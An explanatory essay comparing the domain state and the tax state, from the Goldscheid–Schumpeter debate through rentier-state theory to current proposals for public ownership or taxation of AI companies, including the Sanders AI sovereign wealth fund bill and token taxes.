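# The domain state and the tax state: what follows if governments own AI

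## Goldscheid, Schumpeter and the two ways to fund a state

A domain state funds itself mainly from assets it owns, such as land, mines or company shares, while a tax state funds itself mainly by taxing income and wealth that belong to others. The distinction comes from a dispute in Vienna in 1917 and 1918, when war debt threatened Austria's finances. The sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid wanted the state to acquire property again, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter answered that a tax state could survive the debt. The same two options would apply if artificial intelligence (AI) came to generate a large part of a country's income. The government could tax the companies that run AI systems, and it could also own part of those companies or of the compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run the systems).

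Both terms describe ideal types, simplified models that no real state matches. Modern tax states own forests, railways and shares, and even oil exporters (the "rentier states" of political science) usually levy some taxes. The types differ in whether the state gets most of its revenue from its own property or from taxes.

Goldscheid opened the dispute with *Staatssozialismus oder Staatskapitalismus* ("State Socialism or State Capitalism", 1917), a book that proposed a new field, fiscal sociology, the study of how a state's way of raising and spending money shapes its society and politics, and how they shape it in turn. In *A Sociological Approach to Problems of Public Finance*, published in English after his death, Goldscheid (1958) called the lack of such a theory the most serious deficiency of social science. Schumpeter's reply, *The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918), began as a lecture to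 Vienna's sociological society, as the economist Richard Musgrave (1992) notes in *Schumpeter's Crisis of the Tax State*. Goldscheid had founded that society in 1907, according to the historian Janek Wasserman (2023) in *Eccentric Circles*. Schumpeter enthusiastically adopted the new field and used it to ask where the tax state had come from.

### From the prince's lands to the public treasury

Schumpeter's account deals mainly with Germany and Austria. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, a territorial prince ranked only slightly above the other lords. His power consisted of particular rights, which he held for his own benefit. Some of them, such as the right to hold court, also served the community, but Schumpeter argued that this did not make them public, since the community needs shoes too and shoemaking is not a public affair. A war against the prince's enemies was likewise his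 own business, and he paid for it.

The ruler paid his expenses mostly from what the peasants on his own land owed him. He also collected fees from mints, markets, customs posts and mines, charged Jews for protection, and took income from his courts and towns. Outside the towns he had no general claim to taxes. Schumpeter called this a "domain economy". Mises Wire's *Schumpeter Explains the Origins of the Modern Tax State* points out that he seems never to have written "domain state". Later historians made that phrase the standard counterpart to "tax state".

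By about 1500 the arrangement was failing. Schumpeter looked for causes that the system could not remove, so he set aside the princes' bad management of their estates, which he thought better management could cure. One cause was the expense of the court, where princes paid defiant country nobles to become loyal courtiers and officials. War was a heavier expense. Vassals whose fiefs had long been hereditary in practice had come to feel like independent owners, and they fought badly or stayed at home, so princes hired mercenaries. By Schumpeter's figures, the elector of Brandenburg had an ordinary income of 40,000 gulden a year and the elector of Cologne 110,000. The Habsburgs drew 300,000 from their hereditary lands, enough to keep 6,000 foot soldiers or 2,500 horsemen for a year, while the Ottoman sultan could send 250,000 men.

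So the prince borrowed. When he could borrow no more, he went to the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. He conceded that he had no right to their money and promised never to ask again. He also argued that the Turkish wars were a "common exigency" and not just his private quarrel. The estates accepted this, and Schumpeter thought that by doing so they gave up every paper guarantee against later demands.

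The estates attached conditions to the taxes they granted. At first a grant bound only the lords who had voted for it, and a lord who rode off before the vote owed nothing. The estates often kept the prince out of tax collection and used their own agents to direct the money to its intended purpose. Over the sixteenth century they built their own tax offices, and in Styria and Carinthia they spent part of the revenue on education. There was now a treasury separate from any lord's household finances, and a public sphere separate from the private one. Princes then fought the estates for control of this fiscal administration and won almost everywhere except in England. Modern democracies later took it over from the princes.

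Schumpeter admitted in his notes that every word of his short summary was disputable. The historian Georg von Below held that the *Bede*, a levy that German lords collected in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, was already a public tax. Schumpeter answered that its many exemptions confined it roughly to people under the lord's own jurisdiction, and that the core of his argument would survive even if von Below were right. Historians of early modern Europe still treat his essay as the classic theory of the transition from the domain state to the tax state. Schumpeter also wrote that an iron fist held down the peasant even under the estates' self-government. The libertarian retelling in Mises Wire, which dwells on the services that lords owed in return for dues, could give the false impression that the domain economy was a golden age of liberty.

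### The limit of the tax state

A state that owns little depends on an economy that other people run for their own ends. Schumpeter called the state a parasite in such an economy, in a passage the economist Rudolf Hickel quotes in *Krise des Steuerstaats*. It has to leave people with a financial interest in producing, which limits how much it can take. The limit depends on circumstances. In a burst of wartime patriotism, for example, people bear taxes that would normally stop production.

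Schumpeter argued that every tax on goods has a rate that brings in the most revenue, and that revenue falls if the rate goes any higher. In modern notation, revenue is R = t × B(t), where t is the rate and B is the tax base, the quantity of taxed business, which shrinks as t rises. Revenue peaks where a 1 percent increase in the rate shrinks the base by 1 percent. His examples were the British statesmen Pitt the Younger and Gladstone, who raised revenue by cutting rates that had passed this point.

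The effect of an income tax depends largely on whose income it taxes. Schumpeter argued that an entrepreneur's profit is a premium for introducing something new, and that competitors soon erode it. A state that taxes this profit heavily removes the main private motive for industrial progress, as he thought Austria had done. But Wasserman reports that he supported large taxes on monopoly profits and land rents, because they do not generate growth. By this reasoning, how much tax an AI company could bear would depend on whether its profits come from a temporary lead or a lasting monopoly, which can be hard to tell while the lead lasts.

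Schumpeter doubted that the state could escape the limit by owning firms. In Hickel's summary, public enterprises have to operate within a free economy, and a government cannot extract as much revenue from them as it likes. Ebner (2006) adds that Schumpeter did allow for the state to act as an entrepreneur for a time. But Schumpeter thought a state that took over the whole economy would abolish itself, because no private sphere would remain separate from it.

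### Goldscheid's plan to give the state capital

Goldscheid thought the tax state was already captive to private capital. Austria-Hungary had paid for the war partly by raising taxes but mostly by borrowing, through eight Austrian and seventeen Hungarian war bond issues. Citizens bought some of the bonds, but banks and industrial companies supplied most of the money. As Wasserman explains, Goldscheid argued that wealth, or "positive capital", had gathered in a few private hands, while debt, or "negative capital", had piled up with the state and its poorer taxpayers. The state had to tax the many to pay interest to the few, and it needed the same few to buy its next bonds. He called this an "expropriated state", in which private capital acted as a sweatshop boss between state and people. He thought gradual reform would only rebuild a state that could go bankrupt again.

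His remedy was recapitalization, a one-time transfer of part of private wealth to the state so that it would again have capital of its own. The state would take a share in the country's largest firms, and he thought only the percentage was left to discuss. The transfer would be a levy in kind, meaning that owners would hand over assets instead of money.

Suppose the state imposes a 20 percent levy on a company with 1,000 shares. If the owners pay in money, the state can pay off some of its debt, but it still depends on taxes for income. If they pay in shares, the state receives 200 of them. The debt remains for now, but the state gets a fifth of every future dividend, which it can use to service the debt, and a fifth of the votes.

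This is also why Goldscheid called his goal state capitalism. "State socialism" was a familiar phrase in German, which the economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Socialism*, traces to the socialism that the Prussian and other German authorities professed. Goldscheid complained that state socialism took over industries but left the state's finances as they were, so a government might run the railways and still be a debtor. He wanted to keep the free market and make the state the most powerful capitalist in it, a creditor with income from property. The income was to serve what he called *Menschenökonomie*, a "human economy" that put human development ahead of profit. He did not share many socialists' hope that wartime controls would grow into socialism by themselves.

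Goldscheid's diagnosis is vivid, but he offered little that a reader could check. In a September 1927 preface to a later statement of his theory, he explained that he had left out all figures to make the outline clearer, and he invited critics to test his conclusions against the record of public finance.

### What became of the two plans

Goldscheid and Schumpeter agreed on more than their reputations suggest. In a note to his essay, Schumpeter accepted a one-time levy on wealth, but added that he and Goldscheid understood its meaning quite differently. Goldscheid saw the levy as the start of a new kind of state, while Schumpeter saw it as a way to pay down the war debt so that the tax state could continue.

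After the war, Germany and Austria set up socialization commissions to study public control of industry. Schumpeter sat on the German one and Goldscheid on the Austrian. Backhaus, Chaloupek and Frambach write in *The First Socialization Debate (1918) and Early Efforts Towards Socialization* that neither commission had any direct political effect. In 1919 Schumpeter became Austria's finance minister and proposed a large capital levy, which Wasserman writes was wildly unpopular. Schumpeter also wanted to sell stakes in Austrian firms abroad, which looked unpatriotic, and to repay the debt in full, which alienated the socialist leaders. He lost the post after seven months. His successor, Richard Reisch, drew up a less ambitious levy, but no political camp liked it either, because its rates were too low and it undercounted farm wealth.

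Goldscheid restated his program in 1919 in *Sozialisierung der Wirtschaft oder Staatsbankerott* ("Socialization of the Economy or State Bankruptcy"), with more economic data and draft legislation and much less about the human economy. Among the leading Austrian socialists, only Helene Bauer read it seriously. She shared his goal and understood the details, which made her objections harder to dismiss. She argued that officials would struggle to assess transfers in kind from businesses, that housing and farming raised their own accounting problems, and that the state would need an enormous administration to run the scheme. She also thought the levy was a detour because it left the capitalist state in place.

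Her practical objections are stronger for some kinds of property than for others. The state can take a fifth of the shares in a joint-stock company without valuing the company, and it can hold them with a small staff. A fifth of a farm or an apartment house is much harder to hand over. But even shares have to be valued if a government wants owners of different assets to carry equal burdens.

Goldscheid later claimed the successes of Vienna's socialist city government as proof of his approach. But as Wasserman notes, the city paid for its public works with taxes, without the transfers in kind, so Vienna was, if anything, evidence for the tax state.

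### Who was right

Musgrave judges that Goldscheid and Schumpeter both underestimated the tax state's resilience and its capacity to sustain growing budgets. The record supports him. When Schumpeter wrote, the governments of the richest countries commonly raised around 10 percent of gross domestic product in taxes, according to *Making and Breaking Tax Systems* (2013). Many now raise a third or more. Schumpeter underestimated the tax state again in 1929, when he argued that the income tax was reaching its historical limits. Hickel observes that the burden kept rising and fell disproportionately on wages and salaries. That reliance on wages makes Musgrave's verdict less reassuring, because wages would shrink if AI replaced a great deal of human work.

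The economist Richard Wagner sides with Goldscheid, arguing in *The Tax State as Source of Perpetual Crisis* (2015) that crisis is a lasting property of any system that mixes private and collective property, so no single levy could have ended the crisis. This supports Goldscheid's diagnosis more than his cure. A market economy in which the state owns part of every large firm also mixes the two, so by Wagner's reasoning it should have crises too.

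Wasserman mainly blames Schumpeter, who he says misread Goldscheid, saw no structural weakness in the modern state, and reduced a program of reform to a technique for studying budgets. The charge about budgets seems fair. The charge that he saw no structural weakness goes too far, since Schumpeter wrote plainly that the tax state could collapse. He thought a war debt alone would not cause this, but expected it to happen if people kept demanding more public spending and changed their views on private property.

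No established work on AI appears to use the terms "domain state" and "tax state". Those who want governments to own shares in AI companies, including US senator Bernie Sanders in his bill, do not appear to use Goldscheid's vocabulary either. But their proposals are more like his recapitalization than the prince's domain, because the companies would still trade in a market, with the state as one shareholder among others.

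## The case for owning AI and the case for taxing it

Governments raise more money from taxing work than from any other source, so the argument for owning AI starts with wages. If AI systems do work that people used to do, income shifts from employees to the owners of those systems, and taxes on wages bring in less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP):

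maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the tax base shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1 and α is 0.4, labor taxes can raise at most 37.5 percent of GDP. If AI pushed α up to 0.8, the maximum would fall to 16.7 percent. In money terms, the maximum would stay the same if the economy grew to 2.25 times its size. But that growth might come later than the loss of wages, and a government supporting many people out of work would need more money than before.

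The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) that taxing AI companies' profits, the obvious alternative to government ownership, would miss much of the money from AI. Fast-growing technology companies often lose money for years, and a company without profits owes no income tax. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024. Profitable companies can avoid the tax too. Tesla paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz therefore propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in stock, which a company can issue even without a profit and which large companies issue routinely.

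They also argue that the public has a claim on AI companies because the companies trained their models on what millions of people wrote, drew and posted. Unlike the argument about wages, this would justify a public stake even if nobody lost a job. It is also specific to AI, whereas the argument about wages would apply to any industry that replaced enough workers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits against their tax. If a court ruled that the tax took private property for public use, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, and the tax would raise nothing.

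### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah traces the bill to Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal. The bill's tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including income from data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Both chip makers and companies like OpenAI would therefore owe the tax. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

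Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 percent. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000. The existing owners would keep all their shares, which would then represent half of the company. The Treasury would receive the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, including any shares that carry extra votes.

Sanders's proposal resembles Goldscheid's levy in kind, but Goldscheid wanted the state to own a share of the largest firms in every industry, partly to free it from its creditors. Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies. Its income would pay for direct payments to the public and services such as health care and housing, with none set aside for the national debt.

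A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists from the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder decision but could not pass one alone. It would also name directors to each company's board. These directors would have legal protection if they put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests. This arrangement would give the public more control, but it could reduce the profits the fund is supposed to share.

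The levy is only partly the one-time tax that Sanders's office describes, because whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $2,000, half of it belonging to the state, and it raises $100 from new investors. The company is now worth $2,100, so the state's half is worth $1,050. The new investors' shares are worth $100, which leaves the earlier private owners with $950, $50 less than before. AI companies depend heavily on outside investors, so this rule could slow their growth or push them to borrow instead.

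### What the fund would pay

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated the fund's value from June 2026 company valuations. The bill authorizes an annual payout of 5 percent, which comes to $350 billion before administrative costs, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so the payout would equal roughly 7 percent of federal revenue. To cover half of that revenue at the same payout rate, the fund would need $52 trillion, more than seven times the estimate. If the state still owned half of each company, the companies would have to be worth a total of $104 trillion, compared with the $14 trillion that Sanders's figure implies. The bill is the most ambitious plan for public ownership before Congress, but the United States would still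 be a tax state under it.

Even the $350 billion might be hard to collect. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so a government that wants cash has to sell shares, but the bill forbids any payout that requires such a sale. To raise the money from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year instead, its stake would shrink from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. Avi-Yonah considers two solutions and finds problems with both. The government could use special control rights to force companies to pay dividends, or it could collect more shares each year, which might eventually leave private owners with almost nothing.

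The fund's value would also depend on one industry. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker 2026) reports that the government's 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel had grown to five times its cost by July 2026. But share prices can also fall, and a fund that held only AI companies would have no other assets to offset the loss. If AI shares lost a quarter of their value, a $7 trillion fund would shrink to $5.25 trillion and the annual payment to about $770 a person. The bill bases the payout on the fund's average value over the fiscal year, which would soften the effect of a short fall but not a lasting one. Sanders's office wrote that the companies would bear such losses. The government would indeed owe nobody money, but a fund that owned half of a company would bear half of its fall in value.

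This risk matters less while the fund is small. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but people would probably keep more of their jobs and continue to pay taxes on their wages. If AI replaced a great deal of work, revenue from wage taxes would fall, but the shares might rise. A modest stake in AI therefore works somewhat like insurance for a tax state. A government that drew half of its revenue from AI shares would have much less other revenue to rely on if the shares fell.

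### Voluntary stakes, golden shares and public compute

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, privately pitched a public stake to the Trump administration before Sanders proposed one, as Fortune (2026) recounts. In April 2026 the company published a plan for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth. The fund could invest in diversified, long-term assets and pay its returns directly to citizens, according to Financial News (2026). The same document also recommended higher taxes on capital gains and corporate taxes on AI earnings, as The Decoder reported, so OpenAI treated owning and taxing as compatible. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls its ideas "early and exploratory".

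In the summer, OpenAI discussed a more specific idea, which was to give the government 5 percent of its shares if other AI companies did the same. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent of its shares, the annual payment would be about $100.

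President Donald Trump liked the general idea. In June he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", as Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. In 2025 he had ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a national wealth fund. The stakes he discussed would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

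None of these plans appears to have gone much further by early December 2026. Talks on the OpenAI stake were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and no agreement seems to have followed. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and he would have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI's 5 percent would probably be a passive stake, which gives the government a share of the returns but little or no say in the company. A controlling stake carries enough votes to decide what the company does. A government can also get control without owning much by holding a golden share, which carries special rights such as a veto over certain decisions. The Trump administration has one in US Steel and used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That may have saved jobs, but it earned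 the Treasury nothing. Avi-Yonah wants the government to hold a golden share in the leading AI companies because he cares more about controlling them than about revenue.

A government can also build its own compute. Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the European Union is raising capital for "AI factories" and larger "gigafactories", which are computing centers for developing AI. Of all these forms of ownership, public compute most resembles the mines and lands of Schumpeter's prince, since the state could rent it out and keep the income. But Kalash attributes the program to a wish to depend less on private and foreign infrastructure. A center that gives startups and universities cheap access to its chips may reduce that dependence and still cost the government money every year.

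### How a stake differs from a profit tax

The economist Dean Baker has argued for replacing the US corporate income tax with a government stake in companies equal to the tax rate, currently 21 percent. As Avi-Yonah summarizes the argument, the tax already makes the government a kind of partner, which takes part of the profit in good years and lets companies deduct their losses from later profits. If a company makes a profit of 100 and pays it all out to shareholders, a 21 percent tax and a 21 percent stake both yield 21, but in other cases the yields differ.

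| Case | 21 percent tax, no stake | 21 percent stake, no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of 100, all paid out | The state receives 21 | The state receives 21 |
| Profit of 100, all kept in the company | The state receives 21 now | The state receives no cash, but its shares should gain value |
| Loss of 100 | The state may lose 21 of later tax | The state's shares lose value |
| Profit of 100, paid out but shifted abroad to avoid tax | The state receives little or nothing | The state receives 21 |
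| Shareholder vote | The state has no vote | The state has 21 percent of the votes, unless its shares carry none |

The best argument for the stake is that companies shift profits abroad. A company can report almost no profit to the tax office and an excellent year to its shareholders. If the state is a shareholder, the company cannot cheat it in this way without cheating the other shareholders too. But a stake is worse than a tax when the state needs money soon and the company is still reinvesting everything it earns, as many AI companies are. A stake is also less flexible, because a later Congress can raise a tax rate from 21 to 25 percent but would have to buy shares or impose another levy to enlarge a stake.

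Sanders proposes a government stake in addition to the corporate tax. The state would first take 21 in tax from a profit of 100. If the company paid out the remaining 79, the state would receive half of that, for a total of 60.5. By Schumpeter's reasoning, a lasting monopoly could bear that burden much better than a company with a brief lead.

### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues would tax the use of AI instead of the profits from it. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A token tax is a surcharge on those sales. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents, even if it was losing money.

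The main advantage of the tax is that a government can collect it wherever the customers are. Sanders's fund would do nothing for Argentina, which has no company like OpenAI to take shares from, but Argentina could tax the tokens that Argentines buy. The United States might respond by threatening tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed the revenue of American digital companies. Irwin and colleagues think that a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

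Enforcement would start with the cloud companies that run the models, which would check AI companies' reported token counts. If they could not verify a count, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two steps, so for now a government would need the audit, which is the most intrusive step. A business that ran a freely available model on its own computers could avoid the audit.

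Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens rather than computing operations because a more efficient model needs fewer operations to write the same text, while the number of tokens stays the same. But they set the tax as a percentage of the price. If efficiency halved the price of $1 of tokens, a 10% tax would fall from 10 cents to 5. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

The more serious problem is that Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy for use in production, because they argue that taxing it would distort investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no token tax on that AI, even though such replacements are how a government would lose its wage taxes. The government would have to recover the money elsewhere, for instance through a general tax on consumption.

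### The state as owner and regulator

OpenAI's offer of a stake became public days after Washington delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios noted that accepting the offer would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit such releases. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and a safety delay cut the company's value by a tenth, the Treasury would lose more than $4 billion on paper. Kalash warns that companies might see a small public stake as cheap insurance against lawsuits and strict rules.

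A tax creates a conflict of interest too, because a government that takes 21 percent of corporate profits has a larger claim on OpenAI's future earnings than a 5 percent stake would give it. But the tax applies at the same rate to OpenAI's competitors, including companies that do not exist yet, so the government loses little if one of them overtakes OpenAI. A government that owned shares only in today's leading companies would have a reason to protect those companies from competitors.

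The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects every form of public ownership for this and other reasons. It expects officials to favor politically connected companies and to pressure companies over what their models may output, and it prefers broad-based taxes and general regulations. Much of its evidence comes from older industries under heavy government control. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board set airline routes and fares and ended up protecting the airlines from competition. This evidence is a fair warning about a controlling stake, but it is less relevant to a fund that owns a few percent of each company and never votes.

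Kalash proposes a fund of that kind. It would be separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, its votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it named would have a narrow financial mandate. The government would promise the companies no rescue and no exemption from competition or liability law. These rules would limit political control, but they would remove the public's say in the companies, which Sanders, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want. The fund also could not make a company pay dividends, so to get a steady income it would probably have to sell many of its AI shares and buy other assets, as OpenAI's proposal would allow.

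## The warning that a state living off AI could neglect its people

Income from AI would reach the treasury whether or not most citizens had jobs. This is the main attraction of owning AI companies or taxing them, but it also worries people who have studied countries that live off oil. They argue that a government has less reason to give its citizens a say, and perhaps less reason to look after them, if it does not need their money.

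### Rentier states

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to countries that regularly receive large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from working. According to *Rentier state as an obstacle to development in the Middle East* (Guzowski, 2013), Mahdavy saw 1950 to 1956 as the turning point, because Middle Eastern governments then captured a larger share of the rents that had been going to oil companies. This let them spend heavily without taxing their own people.

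Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defined a rentier state more narrowly, as one where rents dominate the economy and come from abroad, only a few people produce them, and the government receives most of them. In the Arab oil states of the time, 2 to 3 percent of the workforce produced and distributed the oil, which supplied more than 90 percent of government revenue. On political participation, Beblawi wrote that "with virtually no taxes, citizens are far less demanding". His co-editor Giacomo Luciani contrasted "allocative" states, which hand out income from abroad, with "productive" states, which tax their own economies. This distinction is close to the one between the domain state and the tax state.

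In Beblawi's account, the oil states provided for their citizens rather than neglecting them. They offered government jobs as well as schools and health care that were often good and free or nearly free. Kuwait's ruler also bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. But citizens had not paid for any of this, and they received it as favors from the ruler. Taxes in the Gulf are still low. Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, puts them at less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies.

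In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross sorted the possible links between oil and authoritarian rule into three groups. The "rentier effect" is a government's use of money to avoid demands for accountability. The government can keep taxes low, spend on patronage, and prevent the growth of business or civic groups that do not depend on the state. The "repression effect" is spending on soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, for example, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. The "modernization effect" works through education and jobs rather than the government's budget. Economic growth usually educates people and moves them into skilled jobs, where they are better able to organize and harder to replace, but growth from oil may do neither.

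These effects can operate together. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. The modernization effect may be the most relevant to AI, because if machines did most skilled work, people would lose the bargaining power that skilled jobs give them, no matter how the government raised its money.

### Schumpeter's story in reverse

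In Schumpeter's history, princes accepted the estates' conditions because they had run out of money. The argument about low taxes applies the same reasoning in reverse. A prince whose own lands could pay for his wars would not have needed the estates and so had no reason to grant them anything.

Ross cites two studies that fit this reasoning. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. Laurie Brand found that demands for representation grew in Jordan after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but had not created pressure for democracy. Schumpeter's own history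 also suggests that taxpayers can lose the power they gain from a ruler's need for taxes, since most German princes eventually took control of taxation back from the estates.

The estates also mainly represented people with property. A government that lived off taxes on a few AI companies would have to bargain with them, because they could threaten to move or to invest less. If it owned the companies, it would be freer of their demands but no more dependent on ordinary citizens.

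### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from oil to AI. They define the curse as the loss of incentives to invest in ordinary people once governments and companies can rely on AI instead. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because it pays, through taxes and profits, or because people can threaten their power, through votes or revolt.
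2. AI will do more and more work better and more cheaply than people. Companies will first stop hiring junior staff and then replace senior staff too, because competitors that do so will have lower costs.
3. The income will go to whoever controls the AI systems, chips, energy and land. These are expensive, so a small number of companies and governments will control them.
4. Governments will get their revenue from these companies. Schools and support for the unemployed will no longer produce taxpayers, so governments will have less reason to pay for them.
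5. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons will make revolt easier to prevent.

Drago and Laine think this would be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people as soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine also expect competition to push governments toward this even if they don't want it. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone a basic income might fall behind a country that let them reinvest the money.

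They accept that incentives do not settle everything, but they think incentives usually prevail in the long run. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot riders could have it, and they dominated. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. The example supports the step about surveillance and weapons better than the step about taxes, because it concerns who can fight rather than who pays taxes.

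They propose averting catastrophes, diffusing AI and democratizing institutions. To avert catastrophes, they suggest defenses such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. They hope these defenses would give governments less reason to concentrate AI in their own hands, because they think such concentration is the most likely way to bring on the curse. Their objection to concentration applies much more to a controlling stake in AI companies than to a passive one.

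To diffuse AI, developers would first build systems that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and later systems that serve individual users directly. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve. Drago and Laine do not expect reformed institutions to last unless people also keep some economic value, but their account of competition makes that value hard to keep. If companies that keep people involved lose to companies that do not, AI built to assist workers will survive only where a person with AI still does better than AI alone.

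### Why the warning covers taxes too

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about revenue. They think people influence governments openly, for example by voting, and also because governments need them. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, they would also generate most of the tax revenue, and the state would have less reason to develop its citizens' skills or protect their representation.

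Kulveit and colleagues raise another problem with sharing out the money to solve this. People who lived on government payments instead of wages would lose economic influence over the state, and the state would gain influence over them. A government could threaten to withhold a payment like the one in Sanders's bill. The law could make that difficult, but people would depend on the government to obey it.

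Both works are mainly about taxes on AI companies, not state ownership. Drago and Laine write that corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and they would see a rise toward oil's share in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent) as a sign of the curse. But Daoud counts the income of Gulf wealth funds as rent, because it comes from abroad, takes little work and goes to the government. The important difference is therefore whether the income depends on citizens' work. Revenue from a wage tax does, unlike revenue from a profit tax on highly automated companies or a dividend from them. A token tax could go either way, since customers might pay it out of their wages or government payments.

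### A model of concessions

A small model can separate two claims that the warning combines. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the works above. A ruler chooses how much to concede to citizens, from h = 0 (nothing) to h = 1 (everything they ask for). Concessions might include independent courts or a parliament that controls the budget. Citizens pay tax of ah, where a is the amount they would yield at h = 1, and the ruler also receives an income D from AI. Conceding has a political cost of h, because it means giving up power. The ruler wants to make this as large as possible:

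ln(ah + D) − h

The logarithm means that extra money matters less to a ruler who already has a lot. A small increase in h adds a/(ah + D) to the first term for each unit of h and costs 1. The ruler stops where the two are equal, which gives

h = 1 − D/a

or zero once D reaches a.

| Tax citizens yield at h = 1 (a) | AI income (D) | Concessions (h) | Tax paid | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
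| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Until D exceeds a, AI income does not make this ruler richer and only reduces what the ruler needs from citizens. If people's work becomes less valuable, the same AI income does more damage. An income of 2 lowers h by 0.2 when a is 10, but by 0.4 when a is 5.

Now suppose that concessions cost only money, as schools do, and that the ruler simply wants as much money as possible. Tax revenue is 2a√h, so each improvement adds less than the one before. Concessions cost ch, with a no greater than c. Net revenue is then

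2a√h − ch + D

The best choice is h = (a/c)², which does not depend on D. Halving a cuts h to a quarter, however much the ruler earns from AI. For example, if c is 10 and a falls from 10 to 5, h falls from 1 to 0.25. A ruler like this pays for any school that brings in more tax than it costs, and other income does not change that calculation.

This weakens part of Drago and Laine's case. They suggest that a state with oil has no reason to ask its people for money, but a greedy ruler would take both the oil money and taxes. AI income by itself reduces concessions only if extra money matters less to a rich ruler and the ruler loses something besides money by conceding. Both conditions are plausible for political rights, the main subject of rentier-state theory. For schools, the greater danger may be that AI makes people's work less valuable, which could happen even if the government neither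 owned nor taxed AI companies.

Both versions leave out elections and revolt. If votes offset half of the political cost in the first version, the ruler with a = 5 and D = 5 would choose h = 1 instead of 0. If people would rebel whenever h fell below 0.5, the same ruler would choose 0.5. Iran's 1979 revolution overthrew the shah despite the country's oil income. Hootan Shambayati's *The rentier state, interest groups, and the paradox of autonomy* (1994) contrasts Iran with Turkey, where the state relied on taxes. Pressure groups in Turkey focused mainly on the economy, while Iran's revolutionaries justified their cause on cultural and moral grounds.

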